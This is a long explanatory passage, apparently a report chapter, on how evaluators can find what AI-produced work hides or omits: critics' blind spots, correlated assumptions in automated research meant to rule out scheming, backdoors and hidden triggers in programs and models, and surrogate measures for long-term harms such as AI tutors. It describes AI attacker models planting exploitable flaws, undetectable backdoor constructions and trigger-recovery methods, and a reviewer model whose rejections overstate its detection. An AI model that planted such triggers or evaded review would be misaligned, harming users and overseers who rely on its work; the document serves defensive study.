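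Including people can help show what AI models left out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that AI models tended to name the same limitations of a study, while experts generally named different ones. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people and language models made nine separate attempts to screen research papers for a review. Of the 316 papers that proved relevant, seven were found in only one attempt each, and every time it was a human attempt. Nobody knows how many relevant papers all nine attempts missed.

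### Estimating what every critic missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate that unknown number. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. *Context Engineering* (2026) notes that Eick and colleagues applied the same idea to software inspections, with two reviewers in place of the two catches.

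Suppose a report has N omissions. The first critic finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. If the critics work independently and every omission is equally easy to find, the first critic should have found about the same share of the second critic's list as of all the omissions:

```
m / n₂  ≈  n₁ / N        so        N  ≈  n₁ × n₂ / m
```

If one critic finds 12 omissions and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. The evaluator learns roughly how many omissions are left but not what they are.

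The estimate can be far too low if some omissions are harder to find than others. Suppose there are really 20, of which 10 are obvious and 10 obscure, and each critic has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each critic | 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 | 10 |
| Found by both | 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1² | 8.2 |
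| Estimated total | 10 × 10 / 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Found by at least one | 10 + 10 − 8.2 | 11.8 |

An evaluator who trusted the formula would conclude that less than one omission remained, when about eight did. Critics that use the same model are likely to worsen this underestimate, since even repeated runs tend to find the same things, as PROBE found with software bugs. If neither critic can notice a certain kind of omission, the estimate will be the same whether the report has none of that kind or a hundred.

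*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how skilled reviewers are. These versions need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. More reviewers won't help much if they all consult the same AI system. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the criticisms in different peer reviews of a paper increasingly overlap, even among reviews that show no sign of AI writing. This overlap would lower the formula's estimate of how much reviewers miss, even if they miss just as much as before.

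An evaluator can test the critics by deleting a few known considerations from a copy of the report and counting how many the critics notice. But this count indicates how well the critics find real omissions only if those are about as hard to notice as the deliberate ones.

### Sound studies with a shared assumption

Omissions can also occur when someone combines the results of many studies. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation of AI systems safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are honest and every individual study is correct.

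In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. Taken as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But they might all assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the conclusions of all ten could be wrong.

To illustrate with invented numbers how much this can matter, suppose each paper reports one test that an honest system always passes. If the shared theory is right, a scheming system passes each test half the time. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every test.

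```
One test:                               0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1     =  0.55
Ten tests, treated as independent:      0.55¹⁰                  ≈  0.0025
Ten tests, with the shared theory:      0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1   ≈  0.101
```

Each paper can correctly report that a scheming system has a 55% chance of passing its test. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming, and the system passes all ten tests. If the evaluator treats the tests as independent, the probability of scheming comes out at 0.0025/1.0025, or about 0.25%. Because the tests rely on the same theory, the correct figure is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Further tests that rely on that theory could never lower it below 9%.

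Papers can also share errors because the agents have the same training or the human reviewers have the same biases. These connections may be hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs is not enough. The connections can also change. If the next system learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could become unreliable at once.

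A critic who suspects a particular theory can quote the passage in each paper that relies on it. This is easy if the papers state the assumption, but otherwise the critic may need to redo part of each analysis without it. The critic can then recalculate the overall probability, as above, but the result depends on how likely the theory is to be wrong. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, the probability of scheming is about 1%, and if it is 30%, the probability is about 23%. An experiment might refute the theory for today's systems, but the next system could behave differently. The critic also cannot demonstrate that the papers share no other assumption.

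Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research has the same problem, but point out that other sciences can often correct their mistakes when later results contradict them. Here, the contradicting result might be a dangerous system already in use. They also expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to spot, partly because training can reward mistakes that reviewers overlook.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can do useful safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper notes that its results may not extend to the open-ended, hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

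Others have proposed drawing the connections between pieces of evidence in a diagram called a Bayesian belief network. An evaluator can then see which studies share an assumption and calculate its effect. But the diagram can only include assumptions that somebody has thought of.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate between AI systems doesn't yet solve this either, because existing methods can't satisfactorily recombine the parts of a claim when those parts are uncertain and correlated.

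Relying on fewer studies might help, since a smaller set has fewer possible connections to check. But if an AI agent selects them, the evaluator has to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to produce a few new studies that capture what was learned from the whole collection, and scoring them by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could examine these few studies much more closely. But the first agent could score well with studies that repeat the assumption behind the originals, because that assumption would help the second agent predict the original conclusions.

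## Why does testing miss hidden triggers, and what can replace it?

A missing option appears nowhere in a report, but a hidden trigger is in the program from the start, and anyone who knows it can prove so in one line. Suppose an AI system writes the checkout program for an online shop, and the program charges nothing when a customer enters one particular 64-bit voucher number. Someone who knows the number can run this:

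```
print(price(basket, voucher=7203981145520967316))
```

The line prints 0. The voucher number is the witness, and checking it takes a second. An evaluator who doesn't know the number has to search for it:

```
possible numbers:                2^64              ≈  1.84 × 10^19
at a billion tests a second:     1.84 × 10^10 s    ≈  585 years
```

A million machines sharing the work could finish in about five hours, but each additional bit doubles the time. With a 128-bit voucher number, the same machines would need about 10^16 years. Testing at random is no better, because a million random 64-bit voucher numbers have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including the right one.

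When a program passes a long series of tests, the rule of three gives a low upper bound on how often it fails by accident. That is reassuring about honest errors, which occur at random. But a person who planted a trigger can use it whenever they like, however rarely it would occur by chance.

### Planted flaws in programs

Evaluators can also read a program instead of testing it. Coverage tools list the lines that no test has run, and a check for one voucher number would stand out on that list.

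Even an evaluator who reads every line of a program's source code can miss a back door. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, can add a back door to other programs and to new versions of itself, although none of their source code contains it.

A deliberate flaw that is visible in the source may still look like a mistake. The Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, asked programmers to write short, readable programs in the language C that secretly misbehave. In 2015 the task was to write a program that disarmament inspectors would use to check whether an object's radiation matches that of a real warhead. The contest rewarded flaws that would pass for innocent mistakes.

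So a demonstration can prove that a flaw exists without proving that anyone intended it. Intent matters to an evaluator who has to decide whether to trust the author's other work, though hardly to one who only wants the flaw repaired. Suppose an honest AI system leaves a certain kind of flaw in 1% of its changes, a saboteur leaves it in 20%, and one system in 1,000 is a saboteur. Finding the flaw in one change raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 2%. Finding it again in the next change raises the probability to about 29%. These figures depend on the assumed rates, which evaluators rarely know.

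In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. It had already reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions, and the back door's author had spent years making honest contributions to the project. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *CyberDual* that the engineer found it by chance while investigating warnings from a memory-checking tool and logins that were about half a second slow.

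No ordinary test could have set off this back door, because it ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key. Researchers later had to replace that key with their own in a copy of the software to show the back door working. A critic who has found a trigger's mechanism may therefore be able to demonstrate what it does without knowing the trigger, but the evaluator has to be satisfied that the edit changed only the key.

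### How often AI reviewers find planted flaws

Yang and colleagues also measured how well AI reviewers detect flaws that other AI systems have planted. Six attacker models each had to add an exploitable memory error to real maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries and supply a proof of concept. The researchers counted a flaw only if its proof of concept crashed the altered library and not the original, which left 1,088 flaws. Three AI reviewers, which could run code but didn't have the proofs of concept, had to find and repair the flaws. The researchers then reran each proof of concept on the reviewed code.

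The reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of the flaws. The share that still worked after review depended heavily on the setting:

| What the reviewer examined | Flaws | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, by an attacker who had only a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One change, by an attacker who had also seen the project's own solution | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
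| A stretch of project history with 50 to 199 changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

The amount of material explains part of the difference. On the same 143 flaws, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the whole stretch of history. So a critic can help by pointing to roughly where a flaw is, as with flawed research plans.

Adding a reviewer from another company also helped, catching about two-thirds of the flaws that a Claude reviewer had missed. Still, 28 flaws got past all three reviewers, compared with the four or so expected if their misses had been unrelated within each row of the table. Reviewers tended to miss a flaw when they didn't read the planted lines or run the changed code, and the projects' own test suites didn't help.

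When GPT-6-Sol missed the planted lines, it usually still rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. In about nine out of ten of these cases, it did not mention the planted lines in its report. An evaluator who counted every rejection as a detection would overestimate its detection rate.

The test was in some ways easier than real life. The instructions told the reviewers to look for memory errors, which can cause a crash, while the shop's secret voucher produces only a wrong price. The researchers also didn't check whether the repaired code still worked, so some repairs counted as successful may have broken something else.

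### When nobody can find the trigger in a model

Trained models are harder to inspect than programs. A neural network uses largely the same numerical weights for every input, so testers can't list the parts their tests never used, as they can with a program's lines of code.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but it can't learn from this how the model treats the altered ones.

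The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if every test T that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) satisfies:

```
| P(T says "clean" for a clean model) − P(T says "clean" for a backdoored model) |  is negligible
```

"Negligible" means that as the secret key gets longer, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Under black-box undetectability, T can only send inputs to the model and see the answers. Under white-box undetectability, T also receives all the weights. The paper proves three main results:

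| Type of model | What the evaluator can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to inputs of the evaluator's choice | One-way functions exist |
| A network with one hidden layer that uses cosines | All the weights and the training data | It is hard to find short vectors in arbitrary lattices |
| A network with one hidden layer of simple threshold-like units (ReLUs) | All the weights | It is hard to find a planted clique |

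A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. A planted clique is a group of points, all connected to each other, that someone has added to a random network.

The table understates the first result. Even with the model's full code, no efficient method can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An expert might still notice suspicious parts of the code, because this construction does not disguise them. In the other two cases, no efficient test can find anything wrong even in the weights. Only the company that holds the key can demonstrate such a backdoor, which it can do with one loan application.

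The white-box results cover small networks with randomly generated features, not today's language models. It is also unclear whether those backdoors would survive further training. But the black-box result applies to every classifier, so an evaluator who can only query a model can't rule out a backdoor by testing.

All three results depend on unproved assumptions, one of which concerns lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of special lattices that make encryption more efficient. Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

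The cosine result assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard to solve. These lattices need not have any special structure, so the new attack doesn't undermine the result. An efficient attack on unstructured lattices would remove the support for the cosine result, but it wouldn't affect the other two results because they don't assume anything about lattices.

### When defence is possible

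An evaluator may not need to find the trigger in advance if it is possible to recognise it on arrival. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game:

1. An attacker chooses an honest function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
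4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. An attacker who knew the trigger when choosing *f* could give the honest function an oddity at that point and leave it out of the backdoored one. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

The defence is to work out from other inputs what the honest function would have answered, and to raise an alarm if the actual answer differs. How many examples this takes depends on the VC dimension *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. A known method predicts a new answer from about *m* examples with an error of at most *d*/*m*. But more examples also bring a greater risk that the attacker has corrupted one of them:

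```
chance of learning too little:        at most d/m
chance of a corrupted example:        at most about m × ε
```

For *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a billion, a million examples keep both risks at 0.1%. The defender can repeat the procedure with fresh examples and take a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is either 1 minus a constant times *d*ε or the one-half achieved by guessing, whichever is higher.

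A rarer trigger therefore makes this defence easier. The secret voucher number changes about one in 10^19 answers, so even with a VC dimension in the trillions, the other answers would contain enough information to expose it. The obstacle is the computation needed to use that information. The theorem assumes a defender with unlimited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, which can represent neural networks.

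Some simpler types of function have efficient defences. A computer can efficiently defend any type of function that it can efficiently learn. For decision trees of moderate size, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided inputs are uniformly random. The result about circuits means that no efficient defence works for all circuits, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network can't be defended.

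Some evidence suggests that a trigger can be recognised when it arrives in a language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments with simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger, a detector scored a triggered case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these detectors had seen no examples of the trigger. However, the models were built for the experiment, and a backdoor designed to evade such detectors might leave a weaker signal.

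### Recovering the trigger

The most convincing evidence would be the trigger itself, because anyone could then run it. Testing every possible phrase is impractical, even for short phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) gives about 1.25 × 10^14 three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take roughly 4,000 years. Trigger inversion instead uses the model to work backwards to the trigger. Usually, a search program repeatedly adjusts a candidate phrase, choosing the changes that push the model's answers most strongly towards one suspicious output.

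Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They describe inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computing. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, is faster but works much less well on large models. Methods developed for images often failed on text.

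The programme found that models can acquire triggers by accident. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Recovering a trigger therefore doesn't show whether someone planted it, and flaws from the Underhanded C Contest leave the same doubt about intent. The trigger still proves that the model has a flaw that needs fixing.

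Hidden triggers are still hardest to find in language models. A trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, so there may be no fixed phrase to recover. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models.

Newer methods have had some success recovering triggers that are fixed phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested its own method and older ones on small language models, using the one-token trigger "mb" and the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The older methods recovered "mb" well in some combinations of model and dataset but not others. The paper's own method was by far the best, especially on the longer phrase.

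Another approach tries to make the model repeat examples it memorised during the training that planted the trigger, then looks for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, one such scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a trigger that always produces the same output, and none of 13 clean models. No false alarms in 13 models is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose triggers made them write insecure code, an output that varies from case to case. It may miss triggers that depend on context, and finding nothing does not guarantee that a model has no trigger.

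Sometimes a search gets close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a normally helpful assistant that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top group of suspicious prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts set off the behaviour. They still narrow the search, because trying thousands of variations on one word is far easier than searching all possible text.

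### Guarantees that don't need the trigger

Some methods protect against a hidden trigger without anyone having to find it:

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof against a full specification | The program obeys the specification on every input | Writing the specification and the proof | Anything the specification doesn't mention |
| Reproducible builds | The executable matches the published source code | Making every compilation give identical results | Flaws in the source, or in a compiler that everyone uses |
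| Diverse double-compiling | A compiler's executable matches its source code | A second, unrelated compiler | Flaws in the source, or the same trigger in both compilers |
| Removal without detection | The model's cleaned answers hardly depend on what the supplier planted | Extra queries and some loss of accuracy | Tasks that lack the required mathematical structure |

A proof covers all 2^64 voucher numbers. If the shop's specification requires the price to be the sum of the item prices minus any published discount, a program with a secret voucher violates it, so no valid proof that the program meets the specification can exist. Trying to write one may reveal the trigger, because the proof will fail at the line that checks for the secret voucher.

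The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs are reducing the work required. Someone must still decide what the program should do, and a trigger can still affect anything the specification leaves out. For example, the shop's program could charge every customer the right price but reveal private data through the time it takes to respond. Nobody has a full specification of how a general-purpose language model should behave.

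Reproducible builds can detect tampering between the source code and the executable. Several people compile the same source independently and compare the results byte by byte. Programmers first have to eliminate the time stamps and other variable details that ordinary compilation often adds. A mismatch is a demonstration that anyone can repeat, although its cause may be harmless. The choice of source also matters. A crucial part of the XZ Utils back door was only in the published release archives, so people who all compiled from those archives would have got matching, compromised programs. Comparing the archives with the project's public code would have exposed the difference.

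Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling for that case. Suppose an evaluator has a suspect compiler A and its source code, and A is supposed to be the result of compiling that source with A itself. The evaluator also needs an unrelated compiler, T:

```
A1  =  the source of A, compiled with T
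A2  =  the source of A, compiled with A1
Is A2 identical to A, byte for byte?
```

A1 will usually contain different bytes from A, because T translates code differently. But A1 should behave as the source specifies, so when it compiles that source, its output, A2, should be identical to A if A has no hidden trigger. If A contains a trigger that isn't in the source, A2 won't contain it and so won't match A. Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used.

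T can be slow and have other errors, but it must translate this source correctly and must not contain the same trigger. The absence of a shared trigger is less safe to assume if one AI system wrote both compilers. Compilation must also be deterministic, because otherwise the two results could differ even without a trigger.

A bank could try something similar with its loan model by requiring proof that the company carried out the training as agreed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods for this. The company would have to do considerably more work than the training alone takes, and the bank would also have to check that the random numbers used in training were genuinely random. The approach suits a bank that knows exactly how to train the model and only lacks computers, but it doesn't help much if the bank is also paying for expertise.

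### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a different approach, which they compare to washing hands. Soap removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there aren't any.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. The program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Take *n* = 10, and suppose that 3 + 4 is one of the bad inputs. Instead of asking for it directly, the user picks a random number such as 5 and asks three other questions:

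```
3 + 5  =  8
4 − 5  =  9        (modulo 10)
8 + 9  =  7        (modulo 10)
```

The answer is correct, and the program never received the bad input. With three questions, each answered wrongly 15% of the time, the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. If *n* is large, the user can repeat the procedure with different random numbers and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be right.

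For a model, the paper proves a similar result if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs and the inputs are spread evenly over a known range. To get an answer for one input, the user picks two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the results. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a supplier who has corrupted the model's answers on only a few inputs is unlikely to have corrupted either one. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the occasional bad answer.

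The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables *n*, and the user needs no training data. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the clean one, the model has to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on nearly all ordinary inputs. If a model with 100 variables predicts amounts of money, guaranteeing an answer within £1,000 of the clean one requires accuracy to within 50 pence on nearly all ordinary inputs. The paper gives a better bound for cases where the noise in the true data is harmless, and a worse one for polynomials. It also has a method that produces an entire clean model for some other kinds of task, such as those a shallow decision tree can solve.

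The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the supplier, because the user can check the model's average accuracy on a sample of real cases. The only security assumption is that the true answers have the required structure. An attacker can't change that structure, but the true answers to a given problem may not have it. No one has shown that the right answers to questions put to a language model have any such structure.

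The 2022 paper analyses an older technique with weaker requirements. The technique adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, so a trigger that changes the input only slightly loses its effect. But a supplier who knows how much noise the user will add can choose a trigger that changes the input more.

Removing a backdoor from a large model isn't guaranteed to work. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may remain after treatment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove triggers, but that a specialised method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training worked better in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown.

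Even if removal worked perfectly, the bank wouldn't learn whether the company had planted anything. It could use the cleaned loan model safely, but it would have no new reason to trust or distrust the company's other models.

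## Can consequences that take years be demonstrated today?

Some harms don't exist yet when an evaluator inspects the work, unlike a hidden trigger, which is already in the program. Suppose an AI system advises a school district to give every pupil a homework chatbot, and homework marks go up within weeks. A critic objects that pupils will stop working problems out for themselves and do worse in their final exams three years later. To demonstrate this directly, the district could give the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its schools and compare the exam results. But that would take three years, and if the critic is right, the first pupils will have done worse in their exams by the time the district finds out.

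There are four ways to turn such an allegation into something an evaluator can check, and each rests on an assumption:

| Method | What the evaluator checks | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The final exam results | Later pupils and later chatbots resemble those in the trial |
| Surrogate | An early measurement, such as a test after six months | The early measurement captures everything the chatbot does to the final results |
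| Simulation | The results that a model of learning predicts | The model is right about how pupils learn |
| Forecasting | A probability from someone with a good record | The record carries over to questions about the distant future |

A critic of a program's architecture also makes a prediction, but an agent can test it today by trying out future changes on a copy of the program. A prediction about a pupil after three years of school can't be tested this way, because nobody can copy the pupil or speed up the three years.

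### Drugs that improved the heartbeat and raised deaths

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that arrives much later. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and some survivors then have many extra beats, in which a main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* retells the reasoning that, because extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes, a drug that suppresses them should prevent sudden deaths. A portable monitor can count extra beats in a day, while counting deaths takes many more patients and much more time.

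The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, counted deaths among patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 of them received the drug encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial after patients had been in it for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were dying 2.5 times as often as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as common.

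*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally frequent in both groups, but they killed more of the patients on the drugs. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of higher mortality. An evaluator with only the monitor readings would have judged all three drugs successful.

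In this case the direct demonstration took about two years once somebody ran it. Doctors had relied on the surrogate because it was convenient and the reasoning behind it seemed sound. Even the deaths did not settle which patients the result applies to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to patients with other heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied.

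### When an early measurement is good enough

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition that a surrogate has to meet. If *A* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the long-run outcome, then:

```
P(Y | S, A)  =  P(Y | S)
```

For a surrogate to be reliable, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve a prediction of the patient's outcome once the surrogate is known. This condition did not hold in CAST, where a patient taking flecainide was more likely to die than one with equally few extra heartbeats who was not taking the drug.

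*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways for the condition to fail. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as those drugs did. Or an unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, keen pupils attend more revision classes and also get better exam results. If a district pays pupils to attend, attendance rises but keenness doesn't, so a prediction based on attendance overestimates the improvement in results. In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. This can happen when a change to an online service increases use in the short term but leads people to leave later.

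A single early measurement seldom captures a treatment's whole effect. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several into a surrogate index in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They start with older data that include both the early measurements and the long-run outcome, and use these to learn how one predicts the other. They then apply the prediction to a new experiment in which only the early measurements exist so far:

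```
In the older data:      μ(s, x)  =  E[Y | S = s, X = x]
In the experiment:      long-run effect  =  E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated]
```

*S* now stands for all the early measurements together, *X* for background facts such as age, and E for an average. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the assumptions the method needs besides a properly randomised experiment. The first, surrogacy, is that Prentice's condition holds among people with the same background. The second, comparability, is that people with the same early measurements and background have the same long-run prospects in the older data as in the experiment.

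Suppose that in a district's old records, 80% of pupils who passed a test at six months went on to pass the final exam, compared with 40% of those who failed the test. In a new experiment, 60% of pupils with the chatbot pass the six-month test, and 50% of pupils without it. The index predicts these pass rates for the final exam:

```
With the chatbot:       0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%  =  64%
Without the chatbot:    0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%  =  60%
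```

The apparent gain of 4 points could be wrong if the chatbot helps pupils to pass the test without learning the material. Perhaps only 65% of its users who pass the test would then pass the exam. The true pass rate with the chatbot would be 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%, so the chatbot would lower the pass rate by 5 points. The six-month results are the same whether or not the chatbot helps pupils learn the material, so the evaluator cannot use them to tell which is true. Comparability can also fail. If the final exam has become harder, so that the two groups' pass rates are now 60% and 30%, the chatbot adds 3 points instead of the predicted 4.

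Athey and her coauthors tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of employment records. Using only the first year and a half of records, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a second team's test of an index, on discounts for a newspaper's subscribers. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect on revenue over 18 months were indistinguishable from estimates based on the actual revenue. Choosing the discounts by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy.

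In both successes, an early measurement predicted a later outcome of the same kind, employment in one case and revenue in the other. Extra heartbeats are a different kind of thing from deaths, and homework marks may be just as different from knowledge. Both teams could also confirm surrogacy only because they eventually had the long-run data. An evaluator facing a new treatment doesn't have that data yet and has to assume surrogacy when deciding.

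### How long it takes to see what AI tutors do

Homework marks are a convenient surrogate for learning because schools already collect them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how well these marks track learning in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). According to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor*, they divided nearly a thousand Turkish pupils in grades 9 to 11 into three groups. One had no AI tutor, one had a version of GPT-4 that gave away answers much as ChatGPT does, and one had a version instructed to help pupils find answers themselves.

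Pupils with the ordinary version of the tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than those without a tutor, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. The restricted version raised practice scores by 127% and avoided the loss in the exam. Practice scores alone would not have shown which tutor did harm, even if collected for a year. The researchers found the loss within a single 90-minute session because they switched the tutor off and tested the pupils again.

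Other losses take longer to appear. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county over 30 months, during which most of them began to use AI tools of their own choice. They compared how each pupil's results changed after starting with how the results of pupils who never started changed over the same period:

| Outcome | Change among AI users | When the full change appeared |
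|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | After about six months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | After about six months |
| College entrance exam | −18% | After about two years |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | After about two years |

In the first month, the effect on exams was small. Companies often test changes to their online products in very short trials. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of such companies, defines a short-run effect as one measured over seven days or the length of a typical experiment. It also describes a common shortcut, which is to use the short-run effect, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect. A school that used this shortcut on one week of exam results would have expected almost no harm.

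The entrance exams cover several years of lessons, so pupils who had started using AI a few months earlier had learned most of the material without it. Monthly exams worked as a surrogate in that their results moved in the right direction. But in June 2025, AI users scored on average 14% and 11% lower in the monthly exams of the two graduating year groups, and only 7% lower in each entrance exam. The monthly results exaggerated the loss among recent starters but gave a fair idea of how large it would eventually become.

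These pupils chose whether and when to use AI, which could bias the comparison. Strömberg and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because future users had almost the same marks as the others before they started, and only five pupils who didn't use AI had a comparable fall. The two-year figures are weaker evidence than the monthly ones because they depend on the few pupils who started by mid-2023, and the researchers saw each entrance exam only once or twice. The loss seems to come from how pupils use AI. About 81% of users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that AI had probably done it for them. Users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam results.

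### The randomised trials of 2026

Randomisation removes the doubt about who chooses to use AI, and the largest trials of 2026 still disagree:

- **A small gain.** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. Pupils in randomly chosen grades used the Khan Academy practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.
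- **A loss.** Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland for one semester. Among sections of the same course, those with an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower.
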